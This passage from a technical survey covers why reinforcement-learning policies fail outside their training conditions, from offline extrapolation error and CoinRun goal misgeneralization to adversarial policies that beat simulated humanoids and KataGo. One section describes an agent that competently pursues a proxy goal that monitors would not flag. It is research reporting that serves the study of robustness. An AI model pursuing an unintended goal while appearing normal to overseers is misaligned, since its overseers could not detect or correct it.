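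Fujimoto and colleagues call this *extrapolation error*. Estimates can be too high or too low, but the policy picks the actions with the highest estimates, which tend to be overestimates. Missing data is one cause. Another is that when an action has random results, a few recordings can misrepresent what usually follows. The network also fits the most common situations in the log most closely, and the new policy may mostly encounter others.

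Their clearest experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Two agents used the same algorithm and learned at the same time from the same data, but only one of them controlled the robot and collected that data. The other did much worse in every trial. When the agent in control overestimates an action, it tries the action, gets less reward than it expected and corrects the estimate. The other agent can't correct its overestimates this way because it doesn't choose which actions to try. Training on a log of expert behavior didn't help either, because the agent soon drifted to actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

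The difficulty goes away if the agent can collect new data, or if it keeps to actions in the log. For a deterministic environment with finitely many states, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that the value estimate of a policy has no extrapolation error for every possible reward function exactly when the policy uses only recorded pairs of state and action. Their practical algorithm, BCQ, trains a second network to propose actions like those in the log, then adjusts them slightly and chooses among them. It matched or beat the policy that had collected the data in every task they tried.

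This makes the estimates more reliable by keeping the agent close to what the log covers, but it doesn't help a robot that someone has pushed into a state missing from the log. PPO mostly avoids this error because it trains on recent experience from the policy it is updating.

### New environments behave as if they hid something

An agent that explores every training environment thoroughly can still meet a new one. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that better neural networks alone cannot fully solve this problem.

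They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. Each zoo has a hand-drawn map that shows where they are. The robot can read the map, or it can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map correctly, so using the map earns more reward. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is better, but that strategy was second best in every training zoo.

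The map contains all the information the robot needs, so formally no part of the state is hidden, but the robot has not learned to interpret every new map. Ghosh and colleagues treat the uncertainty about how to interpret a new map as if it were a hidden part of the state. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is an environment in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a *partially observed* MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees only part of the state.

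Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the agent's training experience and $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ the probability, given that experience, that $\mathcal{M}$ is the true environment. In the *epistemic POMDP*, each run begins by drawing one environment from this distribution. The full state is the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s)$, and the agent sees only $s$. Their Proposition 5.1 states that a policy's expected reward in this artificial problem equals its expected reward at test time:

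$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big].$$

The proof follows directly from the definitions. It assumes that the agent's initial probabilities were right, which no engineer can check for an open-ended set of environments.

To show the practical effect, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a repeated guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses one of ten labels. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right or has made 20 guesses. They trained an agent with DQN, a standard Q-learning algorithm, on 10,000 pictures. On a new picture, it either got the label right on the first guess or repeated the same wrong guess until it had used all 20.

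Suppose such an agent is right about 90% of new pictures, and so loses an average of 2 points per picture. An agent with equally accurate first guesses that rules out each wrong label before trying another makes at most nine mistakes on a picture, so it loses an average of between 0.1 and 0.9 points. The two agents could have identical scores in training, where the first guess is always right.

An agent without memory cannot rule out labels it has already tried, so its best option is to guess at random in the right proportions. If one label has a 90% probability of being correct and another has 10%, the agent should choose the more likely one three times out of four. Adding the same amount of randomness in every state does not solve the problem, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each state.

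Two constructions in the proofs bear more directly on safety. In one, two environments are equally likely. A first action earns 1 in one environment and −2 in the other, a second action does the reverse, and a third, "stay", always earns 0. Staying is the best choice for an agent without memory that doesn't know which environment it is in. But staying is suboptimal in both environments, so an agent that learns the best policy for either one will never stay. In the other construction, an action earns 1 in most environments and loses $c$ in a fraction $\epsilon$ of them. With $\epsilon = 1\%$ and $c = 100$, always taking the action is optimal in 99% of environments but loses on average. This loss can't be detected from a training set that happens to omit the rare environments.

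Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP, trains four policies on different random resamples of the training environments and penalizes each one for departing from a combined policy, which keeps any action that at least one of the four favors. They tested it on four games from Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, using 200 levels for training. LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO ended up worse than a random policy on new levels, while LEEP avoided this decline. The researchers acknowledge that four policies only crudely represent all the environments that fit the data.

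The problem disappears if one policy is optimal in every environment that remains possible. Memory also helps, because the agent can learn about the new environment as it acts, but only if it can recover from its first mistake. An agent that guesses wrong about a shirt loses one point and can guess again, whereas a robot that misjudges a staircase may not get another try.

### Similar environments can still be hard to learn from

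Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) proved in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that a modest number of training environments can be too few, even when the environments are similar and conditions are favorable.

Their environments share the same states, actions and deterministic transitions. Only the rewards differ, by an amount proportional to $1/H$ per step, where a run lasts $H$ steps and its total reward lies between 0 and 1. One policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them, and a simple algorithm can efficiently solve any single environment. The learner can even test any action in any state without having to travel there. Nevertheless, for some families of such environments, every algorithm needs on the order of

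$$\min\{|\mathcal{A}|^H,\; 2^d\}$$

tests to have an even chance of finding a policy that comes within 1/4 of the best average reward of any linear policy. Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $d$ is how many numbers describe a state and action together. With two actions, 50 steps and $d$ of at least 50, this is about $10^{15}$, ignoring constant factors. At a million tests per second, that would take 36 years.

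The proof uses a branching tree with one path for each sequence of actions. Small differences in reward hide the one path that is good in every environment. Solving a single environment finds a path that is good there, but gives no useful information about which path is good in all of them.

How well a policy that solves one environment does in the others depends on how much their rewards differ. If rewards differ by at most $\xi$ per step and the transitions are the same, any policy's total reward over $H$ steps differs by at most $\xi H$ between environments. Over 1,000 steps, a difference of 0.0001 per step adds up to at most 0.1, so a policy that solves one environment nearly solves them all. A difference of 0.001 can add up to 1, the whole range of possible scores.

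Malik and colleagues also found that the problem becomes tractable when the environments share deterministic transitions and the shared policy is nearly optimal from *every* state, not just the usual start. The number of tests then grows only polynomially. In the hard case, the shared policy is guaranteed to be good only along its own route. The hardness result is a worst-case theorem, so it rules out a general guarantee that similarity between environments is enough to make the problem tractable, but it doesn't show that walking robots or cars face such a family of environments.

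Learning from logs adds another obstacle when logs from several environments are merged without recording which environment each run came from. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the merged log can't be distinguished from the log of a single "average" environment, which can be misleading.

The example has two environments and three actions. The log includes the first and third actions only where their reward is 1, and the second action only where its reward is 0. An algorithm that relies on the logged rewards never picks the second action and averages 0 over the two environments, whereas always picking the second action would average 0.5.

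Labeling the runs during training removes this problem. Wang and colleagues give algorithms that use these labels. The algorithms' shortfall on new environments has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training environments, so halving it takes four times as many environments. The second depends on how well the logs cover the actions of the best policy, and adding environments whose logs have the same gaps doesn't reduce it.

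### Safe behavior can change more abruptly than ordinary behavior

Sometimes an agent faces a new task in a familiar environment. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that safe behavior is then harder to generalize than the ability to do the task.

Suppose a drone has to reach a target behind a wall. If it ignores the wall, a small change in the target's position changes its heading only slightly. A safe drone flies around the left end of the wall for targets on the left and around the right end for targets on the right, so moving the target one centimeter across the midline can completely change its route. A network trained on a few targets is much more likely to correctly infer the gradual change in heading than the abrupt change in route.

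The *Lipschitz constant* of a function measures how abruptly it can change. It is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it:

$$\text{Lip}(f) = \sup_{Q_1 \neq Q_2} \frac{\|f(Q_1) - f(Q_2)\|}{\|Q_1 - Q_2\|}.$$

Slutzky and colleagues apply this to a regulator problem like the one above, with disturbances and a cost matrix $R$ for actions. The task is a matrix $Q$ that sets how much each deviation of the state matters. For each $Q$, one controller, $K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)$, gives the best average result under random disturbances. Another, $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$, gives the best result under the worst disturbance of limited total size. Under certain conditions they prove that

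$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)}\; \text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}),$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the extremes of $A$, $B$ and $R$ line up. If $\alpha$, $\|B\|$ and $\|R^{-1}\|$ are all 1, the factor is $1/(6\|A\|)$. For $\|A\| = 0.05$ the safe controller can change at least 3.3 times as abruptly as the other.

The conditions are restrictive. In this example they require $\|A\|$ to be below about 0.26, so the system must lose roughly three quarters of any deviation at every step even without control. Walking robots and quadcopters don't meet this requirement, because they fall without control. When $\|A\|$ is above $1/6$, the factor is less than 1, so the inequality no longer shows that the safe controller is more abrupt. In numerical tests with random matrices, however, the estimated Lipschitz constant was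 consistently higher for the safe controller, even when the conditions didn't hold.

The researchers then trained neural networks to imitate three teachers that fly a simulated quadcopter to a given target. One teacher ignored safety, one avoided forbidden regions, and one could withstand any pushes up to a certain strength. The errors below measure how far each network's outputs were from its teacher's.

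| Teacher | Error on training targets | Error on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Withstands pushes | 0.71 | 194.16 |

All three networks copied their teachers well on the targets they had practiced. On new targets, the errors of the two networks with safe teachers were about six and eight times as large as those of the network with the unsafe teacher. Even that network did far worse on new targets than on old ones. These errors don't include collisions, so they don't show how often the imitators of the safe teachers would have entered a forbidden region.

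The study concerns imitation and new tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about how a reward-trained policy acts in a new state. It also relies on earlier research to connect a high Lipschitz constant with poor generalization. The argument would no longer be convincing if small changes in the task description changed the safe action only slightly, and Slutzky and colleagues suggest learning descriptions that have this property. For the drone behind the wall, it might be enough to include which end of the wall to fly around, but someone would still have to work out the correct end for each new target.

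## Simulation experiments that change the environment after training

In theory, training can leave an agent's behavior in new situations undetermined. Experiments show how poorly agents perform in such situations after training, and simulators make these experiments easy to run. Researchers train a policy, stop all learning, change something about the environment, and measure how the score changes. They usually report the *generalization gap*, which is the average score in the training environments minus the average score in new ones.

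The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2022. Their exact percentages reflect the algorithms and networks of those years and are now mostly of historical interest. Researchers still use the same experimental designs, though, and a 2026 study of how they measure the performance gap affects how to interpret both old and new results.

### One filled line in Amidar

Amidar is an Atari game much like Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid, earns points the first time it covers each line segment, and loses if it touches any of five enemies. Witty and colleagues built a copy of the game that let them edit its state directly. In one test, they marked a single segment as already covered before play began. This left the player slightly closer to finishing the level, but the trained agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude.

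The agent had been trained with a variant of DQN for about 50 million moves, always from the same starting position. The researchers tried five types of edit: filling one to four of the 88 segments, adding a segment, removing enemies, shifting one enemy along its path, and starting the player somewhere else. Filled segments and new starting positions hurt the agent's performance most. In those games the agent mostly stood still and often lost without finishing a single segment.

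The edited games might have been harder, so the researchers also trained a new agent on each version. These agents reached 94% of the normal score with an added segment, 90% with new starting positions, 77% with filled segments and 74% with a shifted enemy, so good play was possible in all four. The agent trained with enemies removed reached only 14%, so a low score in that version is weak evidence of poor generalization.

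The original agent's estimates of its future reward were about right in the normal game but always too high in unfamiliar states, so anyone monitoring them would have seen no warning. Starting each training game with 50 random moves was the most effective remedy, and it nearly doubled the agent's reward in the edited games. Training for longer made generalization slightly worse.

These results come from one game and one family of algorithms, and memorization works better in Amidar than in most tasks. The game has no randomness and its enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an agent that always starts from the same place can score well by repeating one route.

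### Physics inside and outside the training range

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the physics instead. They used six simulated control tasks, including Hopper, the one-legged robot, which had to walk 20 meters. Each task came in three versions. One had fixed physics, one drew new values at random from a range around the fixed ones before every run, and an "extreme" version drew every value from outside that range. For Hopper the values were:

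| | Fixed | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

Interpolation here means training and testing on the random version. The extrapolation score combines three success rates,

$$\left(p_{\text{fixed}\to\text{random}} \cdot p_{\text{fixed}\to\text{extreme}} \cdot p_{\text{random}\to\text{extreme}}\right)^{1/3},$$

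where the arrow runs from the training version to the test version. The table below gives the share of successful runs. A2C is another policy-gradient algorithm. EPOpt is a method that here learned from all runs at first and, for about the last third of training, only from the worst tenth.

| | Fixed physics throughout | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, six tasks | 78% | 71% | 48% |
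| A2C, six tasks | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| EPOpt with PPO, six tasks | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| PPO, Hopper only | 86% | 40% | 10% |

The last column supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. Only one of the three tests it combines takes an agent with varied training outside its training range, while the other two use agents trained in a single setting. Packer and colleagues also chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on fixed physics would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. The size of the drop therefore partly reflects their choice. The ordering of the scores is more informative, because they fell from the first column to the last in the individual tasks as well. Plain A2C and PPO mostly generalized better than the specialized methods, some of which barely learned the tasks.

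More recent results look similar. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on the default physics of four simulated machines and tested it on 100 other settings that scaled two physical parameters by factors between 0.1 and 3. They then trained it on 26 settings. The average test score rose from 622 to 1,260 for Hopper and from 2,563 to 4,956 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. It rose less for Ant, from 2,155 to 2,741. They ran only five trials per task, and the HalfCheetah scores varied widely between trials.

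The researchers' own method trains only on the default physics, but uses total scores from 25 other settings to adjust the reward. It generalized about as well as training on all 26. They also tested it with factors of up to 4.5. Scores stayed high in most tasks when one parameter went beyond 3 and the other stayed in range, but dropped sharply when both went beyond 3, which a test that changes one parameter at a time would have missed.

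### How many training levels it takes

The layout of a video game level has no range, unlike a physics parameter, so researchers generate levels by computer, train agents on some and test them on others. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built the game CoinRun for this purpose in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without touching an obstacle. They trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and did the same in randomly generated mazes. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

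| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new | Mazes, training | Mazes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | – | – |
| 500 | 99 | 80 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 98 | 85 | 92 | 68 |
| 4,000 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 78 |
| 16,000 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 87 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 99 | 98 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99 | 99 |

Agents trained on 500 levels failed fewer than 1% of those levels and about 20% of new ones. The gap between the two failure rates closed at roughly 16,000 training levels in CoinRun and 128,000 in the mazes, so the number of levels needed depends on the task. Closing the gap doesn't mean the agent is safe, since even agents that were given a new level in every training run failed about 1.7% of CoinRun levels.

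Better training reduces the number of levels needed. Cobbe and colleagues found that deeper networks helped, as did standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalizing large weights or masking random parts of the image. With 500 levels, making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these remedies.

CoinRun later became the first of 16 games in the ProcGen benchmark. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents on these games in the same way in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, and found that closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In one experiment, they always presented the training levels in the same order, and an agent had to finish each level before moving to the next. Most agents became good at the first several levels, and their training scores rose steadily. But when the researchers shuffled the order, the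 agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### Known dangers in new places

Average scores don't distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, counted the two separately. Their agent moves on a five-by-five grid with one goal square and one lava square. Stepping into the lava is a catastrophe, while running out of time after fifty steps is an acceptable failure.

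The dangers were the same in training and testing, and only the layout changed. Even after training on 1,000 grids, agents could do perfectly on those grids and still walk into the lava on new ones. When an agent failed to reach the goal, it often ended in the lava instead of running out of time. Showing the agent the whole map, instead of revealing it gradually, helped it reach the goal more often but had little effect on catastrophes.

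Two simple additions reduced the number of catastrophes. The first averaged the value estimates of nine separately trained networks, so that a single network's mistake counted for less. The second was a classifier that learned which actions had led straight into lava and blocked similar ones. When agents trained on more than 100 grids, the classifier also made them solve fewer new grids, possibly because it blocked too many actions.

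In a simplified CoinRun where lava was the only danger, Kenton and colleagues found that combining five PPO agents barely reduced catastrophes. They suspect this is because a mistake on the grid leads to lava one step later, while an agent in CoinRun jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, with no way to change course. OATML, the Oxford group behind the study, adds that agents voting afresh at every step can produce an incoherent sequence of moves.

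When the five agents had trained on only ten levels, their disagreement still helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less at ten steps ahead, and less when the agents had trained on more levels. A one-step warning is of limited use because the agent is already in the air when it is one step from the lava.

### A competent agent that pursues the wrong goal

The agents that stood still in Amidar had lost their competence, but an agent can also stay competent in a new environment and use its skills for something other than what its designers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin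 and ran to the right end.

They call this *goal misgeneralization*, as opposed to a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent takes. Let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ be the probability of that path if it came from an agent optimizing some reward, averaged over possible rewards, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ its probability if it came from a policy with no particular goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the intended reward is low and, on average,

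$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

They could compute these probabilities only in a small grid world. In the larger games they had to infer the goal from behavior, which leaves some doubt. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level, although further tests suggested that its goal was to move right.

When the coin is always on the right, an agent that runs right earns the same reward as one that seeks the coin, and running right is probably easier to learn. Agents went for the coin far more often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

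Poor extrapolation was harder to correct in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese in the upper right corner, and it kept heading for that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training helped only once the region was quite large. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, which left open whether color or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

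In a third game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

The two failures require different safeguards. A competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach states much worse than the accidents an incompetent agent causes, and its behavior may look normal until then. For example, a monitor that detects falls, collisions or erratic movement would not flag an agent that runs smoothly past the coin.

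The problem can also be hard to see when an agent's score looks like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a player crossing the level often runs into the coin by accident. The 3.6-percentage-point difference may come only from the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive.

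### Comparing the score with random play

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) argues that every generalization gap should be compared with the score of a policy that picks its actions at random on the same levels. This comparison can change what the gap means. Keshari trained PPO for 8 million steps on 200 levels of eight ProcGen games and tested it on 100 new levels.

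The test also depends on how the policy picks its actions. For each image, a ProcGen policy outputs a probability for each of 15 actions. One can *sample* from these probabilities, as PPO does during training, or always take the most probable action, which is called the *greedy* rule. The network's weights are the same either way, but the scores on new levels were often very different:

| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
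|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |

In Miner, sampling scores five times as much as random play, while the greedy rule scores only about half as much as random play. This is likely because a greedy policy can get stuck. If it walks into a wall, sees the same image and picks the same action again, it will stay there until time runs out, whereas random choices eventually free it. Keshari didn't confirm this explanation, but did test an alternative. Several of the 15 actions have identical effects, so the policy's probability of moving left might be split among several "left" actions, and the greedy rule might then pick a less probable move. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions did not fix the greedy policy's poor performance.

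Neither rule is always better, since the greedy one did better in FruitBot. A safety tester therefore has to use the same rule as the deployed system. If an engineer tests a policy with sampled actions and then switches to greedy ones for smoother behavior, the test doesn't cover the deployed policy.

The comparison with random play is especially useful in Heist, a game in which the player collects keys to reach a gem. Each level gives a reward of 10 or nothing, so the average scores imply that the sampled policy solved about 29% of new levels and random play about 32%. Keshari then trained policies for 25 million steps. The score on the training levels rose from 4.42 to 6.94, well above random play's 3.54, but the score on new levels was 3.00, still no better than random. These longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so training length was not the only change.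 Without the random score, a reader might take 3.00 out of 10 as evidence that some of the skill had transferred.

A small gap can also be misleading if the scores themselves are poor. With greedy actions, the 8-million-step Heist policy had a gap of only 0.71, because it did worse than random play on both sets of levels.

Keshari also examined the published code of twelve earlier ProcGen projects. Eleven tested agents on new levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents, though nine did so without explicitly choosing to in the test code. Sampling doesn't make their results wrong, since they treated training levels and new levels the same way. Keshari's own agents had less training than is standard and scored lower, and the study covers half of ProcGen's games with few runs of each. An agent can also beat random play without playing competently.

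### Policies that do generalize

Deep reinforcement learning can produce policies that work far outside the training range. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023) trained agents on small planning puzzles and tested them on larger ones. In one puzzle, the agent restacks blocks into a tower. After training with four to seven blocks, it solved all 23 test problems, which had up to 17 blocks. In another, a robot carries balls between rooms. After training with up to nine balls, it could handle 50.

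With the better of their two training algorithms, the policy solved every test problem in six of the ten domains. Three features of the setup help explain this success:

- **Input.** The policy receives a list of true facts, such as "block A is on block B", instead of an image. Nothing irrelevant can change.
- **Network.** A graph neural network applies the same small set of learned functions to every object and every relation, however many there are. A tower of 17 blocks involves the same relations as a tower of five.
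- **Training states.** Each update starts from a state drawn at random from *all* the states that are reachable in a training problem. When the researchers followed the policy for several steps instead, as standard reinforcement learning does, the results got worse.

The last point fits the theory of policy gradients in linear systems, where training from starting states that cover every direction removed the ambiguity. Such coverage is possible here because small puzzles have few enough states to list.

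In Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, the best policy solved 77% of the test problems. The network could not express whether a package's vehicle was already in the right city. The shortest plans are also so hard to compute that no compact rule can always find them, although simpler rules can reach the goal. After Ståhlberg and colleagues added the missing fact about vehicles to the input and stopped rewarding the shortest plan, the policy solved every problem. In Spanner, where an agent can leave behind a tool that it needs later, the policy failed on larger problems, apparently because training had rarely included such dead ends.

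So deep reinforcement learning can produce policies that extrapolate well. But these policies need an exact description of the state and a list of every state that could come next, and a robot on a wet floor has neither.

Very broad training is the other route to generalization, and it requires less knowledge of the problem. In *Kinetix* (2024), Matthews, Beukman and colleagues trained a single agent on tens of millions of randomly generated two-dimensional physics tasks. The agent could then solve some human-designed tasks it had never practiced, and it learned others faster than an agent trained from scratch.

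A *vision-language-action model* is a robot foundation model that starts from a network trained on large collections of images and text, and learns to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compares tuning such a model in simulation with PPO and tuning it to copy demonstrations. PPO generalized better to new objects and instructions and to new starting positions. The two methods did about equally well when only the appearance of the scene changed.

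These models can still be fragile. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes seven aspects of a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, including the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes, above all to the camera or the starting pose, could cut success from 95% to below 30%. Changing the instruction made little difference because the models tended to ignore it. This resembles what happened in CoinRun, because a model can score well without using the instruction if the scene alone shows what the task is. Most of the tested models had learned by imitation, so the result is stronger evidence about this type of model than about reinforcement learning.

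### What broad training buys and what a simulated test leaves out

Broad training makes a policy more reliable within the range of variation it covers, and sometimes a little beyond, but the variation has to be of the right kind. The standard agent in *CoinRun* had trained on 100,000 levels, about six times as many as it took to close the gap between training and test performance in the original experiments. Testing it on new levels from the same generator would probably have shown almost no gap. Such a test could not have revealed that the agent was ignoring the coin, because the generator put every coin in the same place. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels mostly fixed the problem, but someone first had to think of moving it.

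The same limit applies to the simulator itself. If the simulated motors respond instantly in training, they also do so in the test, so a policy that depends on instant response will pass. Trials on real hardware are the only way to find such errors.

Testing is also difficult because parameters can change in many combinations. If each of three physical parameters can be below, inside or above its usual range, there are 27 regions. Packer and colleagues' random version covers one of them, and their extreme version covers the eight in which all three parameters are out of range. Neither version covers the other 18, where one or two parameters are out of range. With ten parameters there are 59,049 regions, and 10,000 random test runs would leave at least 83% of them unvisited. Most of those regions may be harmless, but nobody can identify the harmful ones from an average over the runs.

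## Deliberate searches for states that make a policy fail

Random tests are a poor way to find rare failures. If a policy fails in one run out of 10,000, there is a 90% chance that a thousand random runs will include no failures. The odds are worse if several things have to go wrong in sequence. If a walking robot falls only after one specific sequence of twenty pushes, each from the left or the right, random pushes would produce that sequence about once in a million tries.

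A deliberate search can be much faster because it learns from near misses. If one push makes the robot wobble, the search can try similar pushes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reports that targeted searches on a simulated humanoid and a simulated car found failures, and estimated how often they occur, in minutes to hours instead of days. A good agent fails too rarely for the method to learn much from its failures, so the method first learned what made similar but less robust agents fail.

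### Training an adversary

The usual method is to treat whatever disturbs the policy as a second agent, the *adversary*, and train it with reinforcement learning. The policy under test, the *victim*, stays fixed, so for the adversary it is just part of the environment. The adversary's policy $\pi_{\text{adv}}$ solves

$$\max_{\pi_{\text{adv}}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r^{\text{adv}}_t\right] \quad \text{with } d_t \in \mathcal{D} \text{ at every step},$$

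where $d_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of allowed disturbances, and $r^{\text{adv}}_t$ is a reward for making the victim fail.

In a game, the adversary is rewarded for winning. For a walking robot, *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) penalized the adversary for every step the robot survived and added small rewards for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its joints. The paper also tried reversing the sign of the robot's reward, but that adversary never learned to make the robot fall. A fallen robot scores zero, while one that walks badly keeps collecting penalties, so the adversary got more reward by making it walk badly.

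What a result means depends on the limits placed on the adversary. Applying a force of 10,000 newtons to a 50-kilogram robot would not usefully test its controller. Shi and colleagues therefore limited how large each disturbance could be and how quickly it could change. They also penalized abrupt changes, because otherwise the adversary jumped between the two extremes of the allowed range, which real sensor errors rarely do.

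### Opponents that win without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) let an adversary control one player's body in a simulated two-player game. The adversary could not inspect the victim's network or alter the victim's observations directly. The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained through self-play, in which agents practice against earlier versions of their opponents.

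In one game, a humanoid runner has to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of games. An adversarial blocker won 86% after less than 3% as much training as the runner. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's reading of its opponent's position with a constant. The runner, now unable to see the adversary, beat it 99% of the time. The same change made the runner worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose to 78%. So the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Those observations were accurate, but they produced activations in the runner's network very unlike those in normal games.

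Blockers that moved at random or lay limp were also unfamiliar to the victims, but they won less than 1% of games, though such opponents won 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout. Most of the victims could therefore cope with many states outside their training, and it took a search to find the ones they couldn't. The search did not always succeed. In sumo wrestling, where lying down means losing, the adversary did worse than normal opponents against two of the three humanoid victims.

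Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Training the runner against both opponents mostly prevented this. Gleave and colleagues then searched again and found new adversaries that won at least as often as the first one. These tripped the runner instead of confusing it, which suggests that retraining had fixed the original weakness but left a more ordinary one.

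### Superhuman Go programs

The simulated humanoids were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned through self-play. Before each move it examines possible continuations, and the number of positions it examines is its number of *visits*.

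The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game early. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and searched again. The second adversary exploited KataGo's tendency to misjudge large groups of stones that form a ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

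The adversary plays badly and loses to human amateurs. But a Go expert on the team learned the strategy from its games and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server. Other people have beaten several other top Go programs the same way.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original adversary almost completely, but with more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the improved program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses. One alternated between training the victim and training the adversary for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in local patches, with a vision transformer,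 which can relate distant parts of it directly.

| Go program | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also practice on newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

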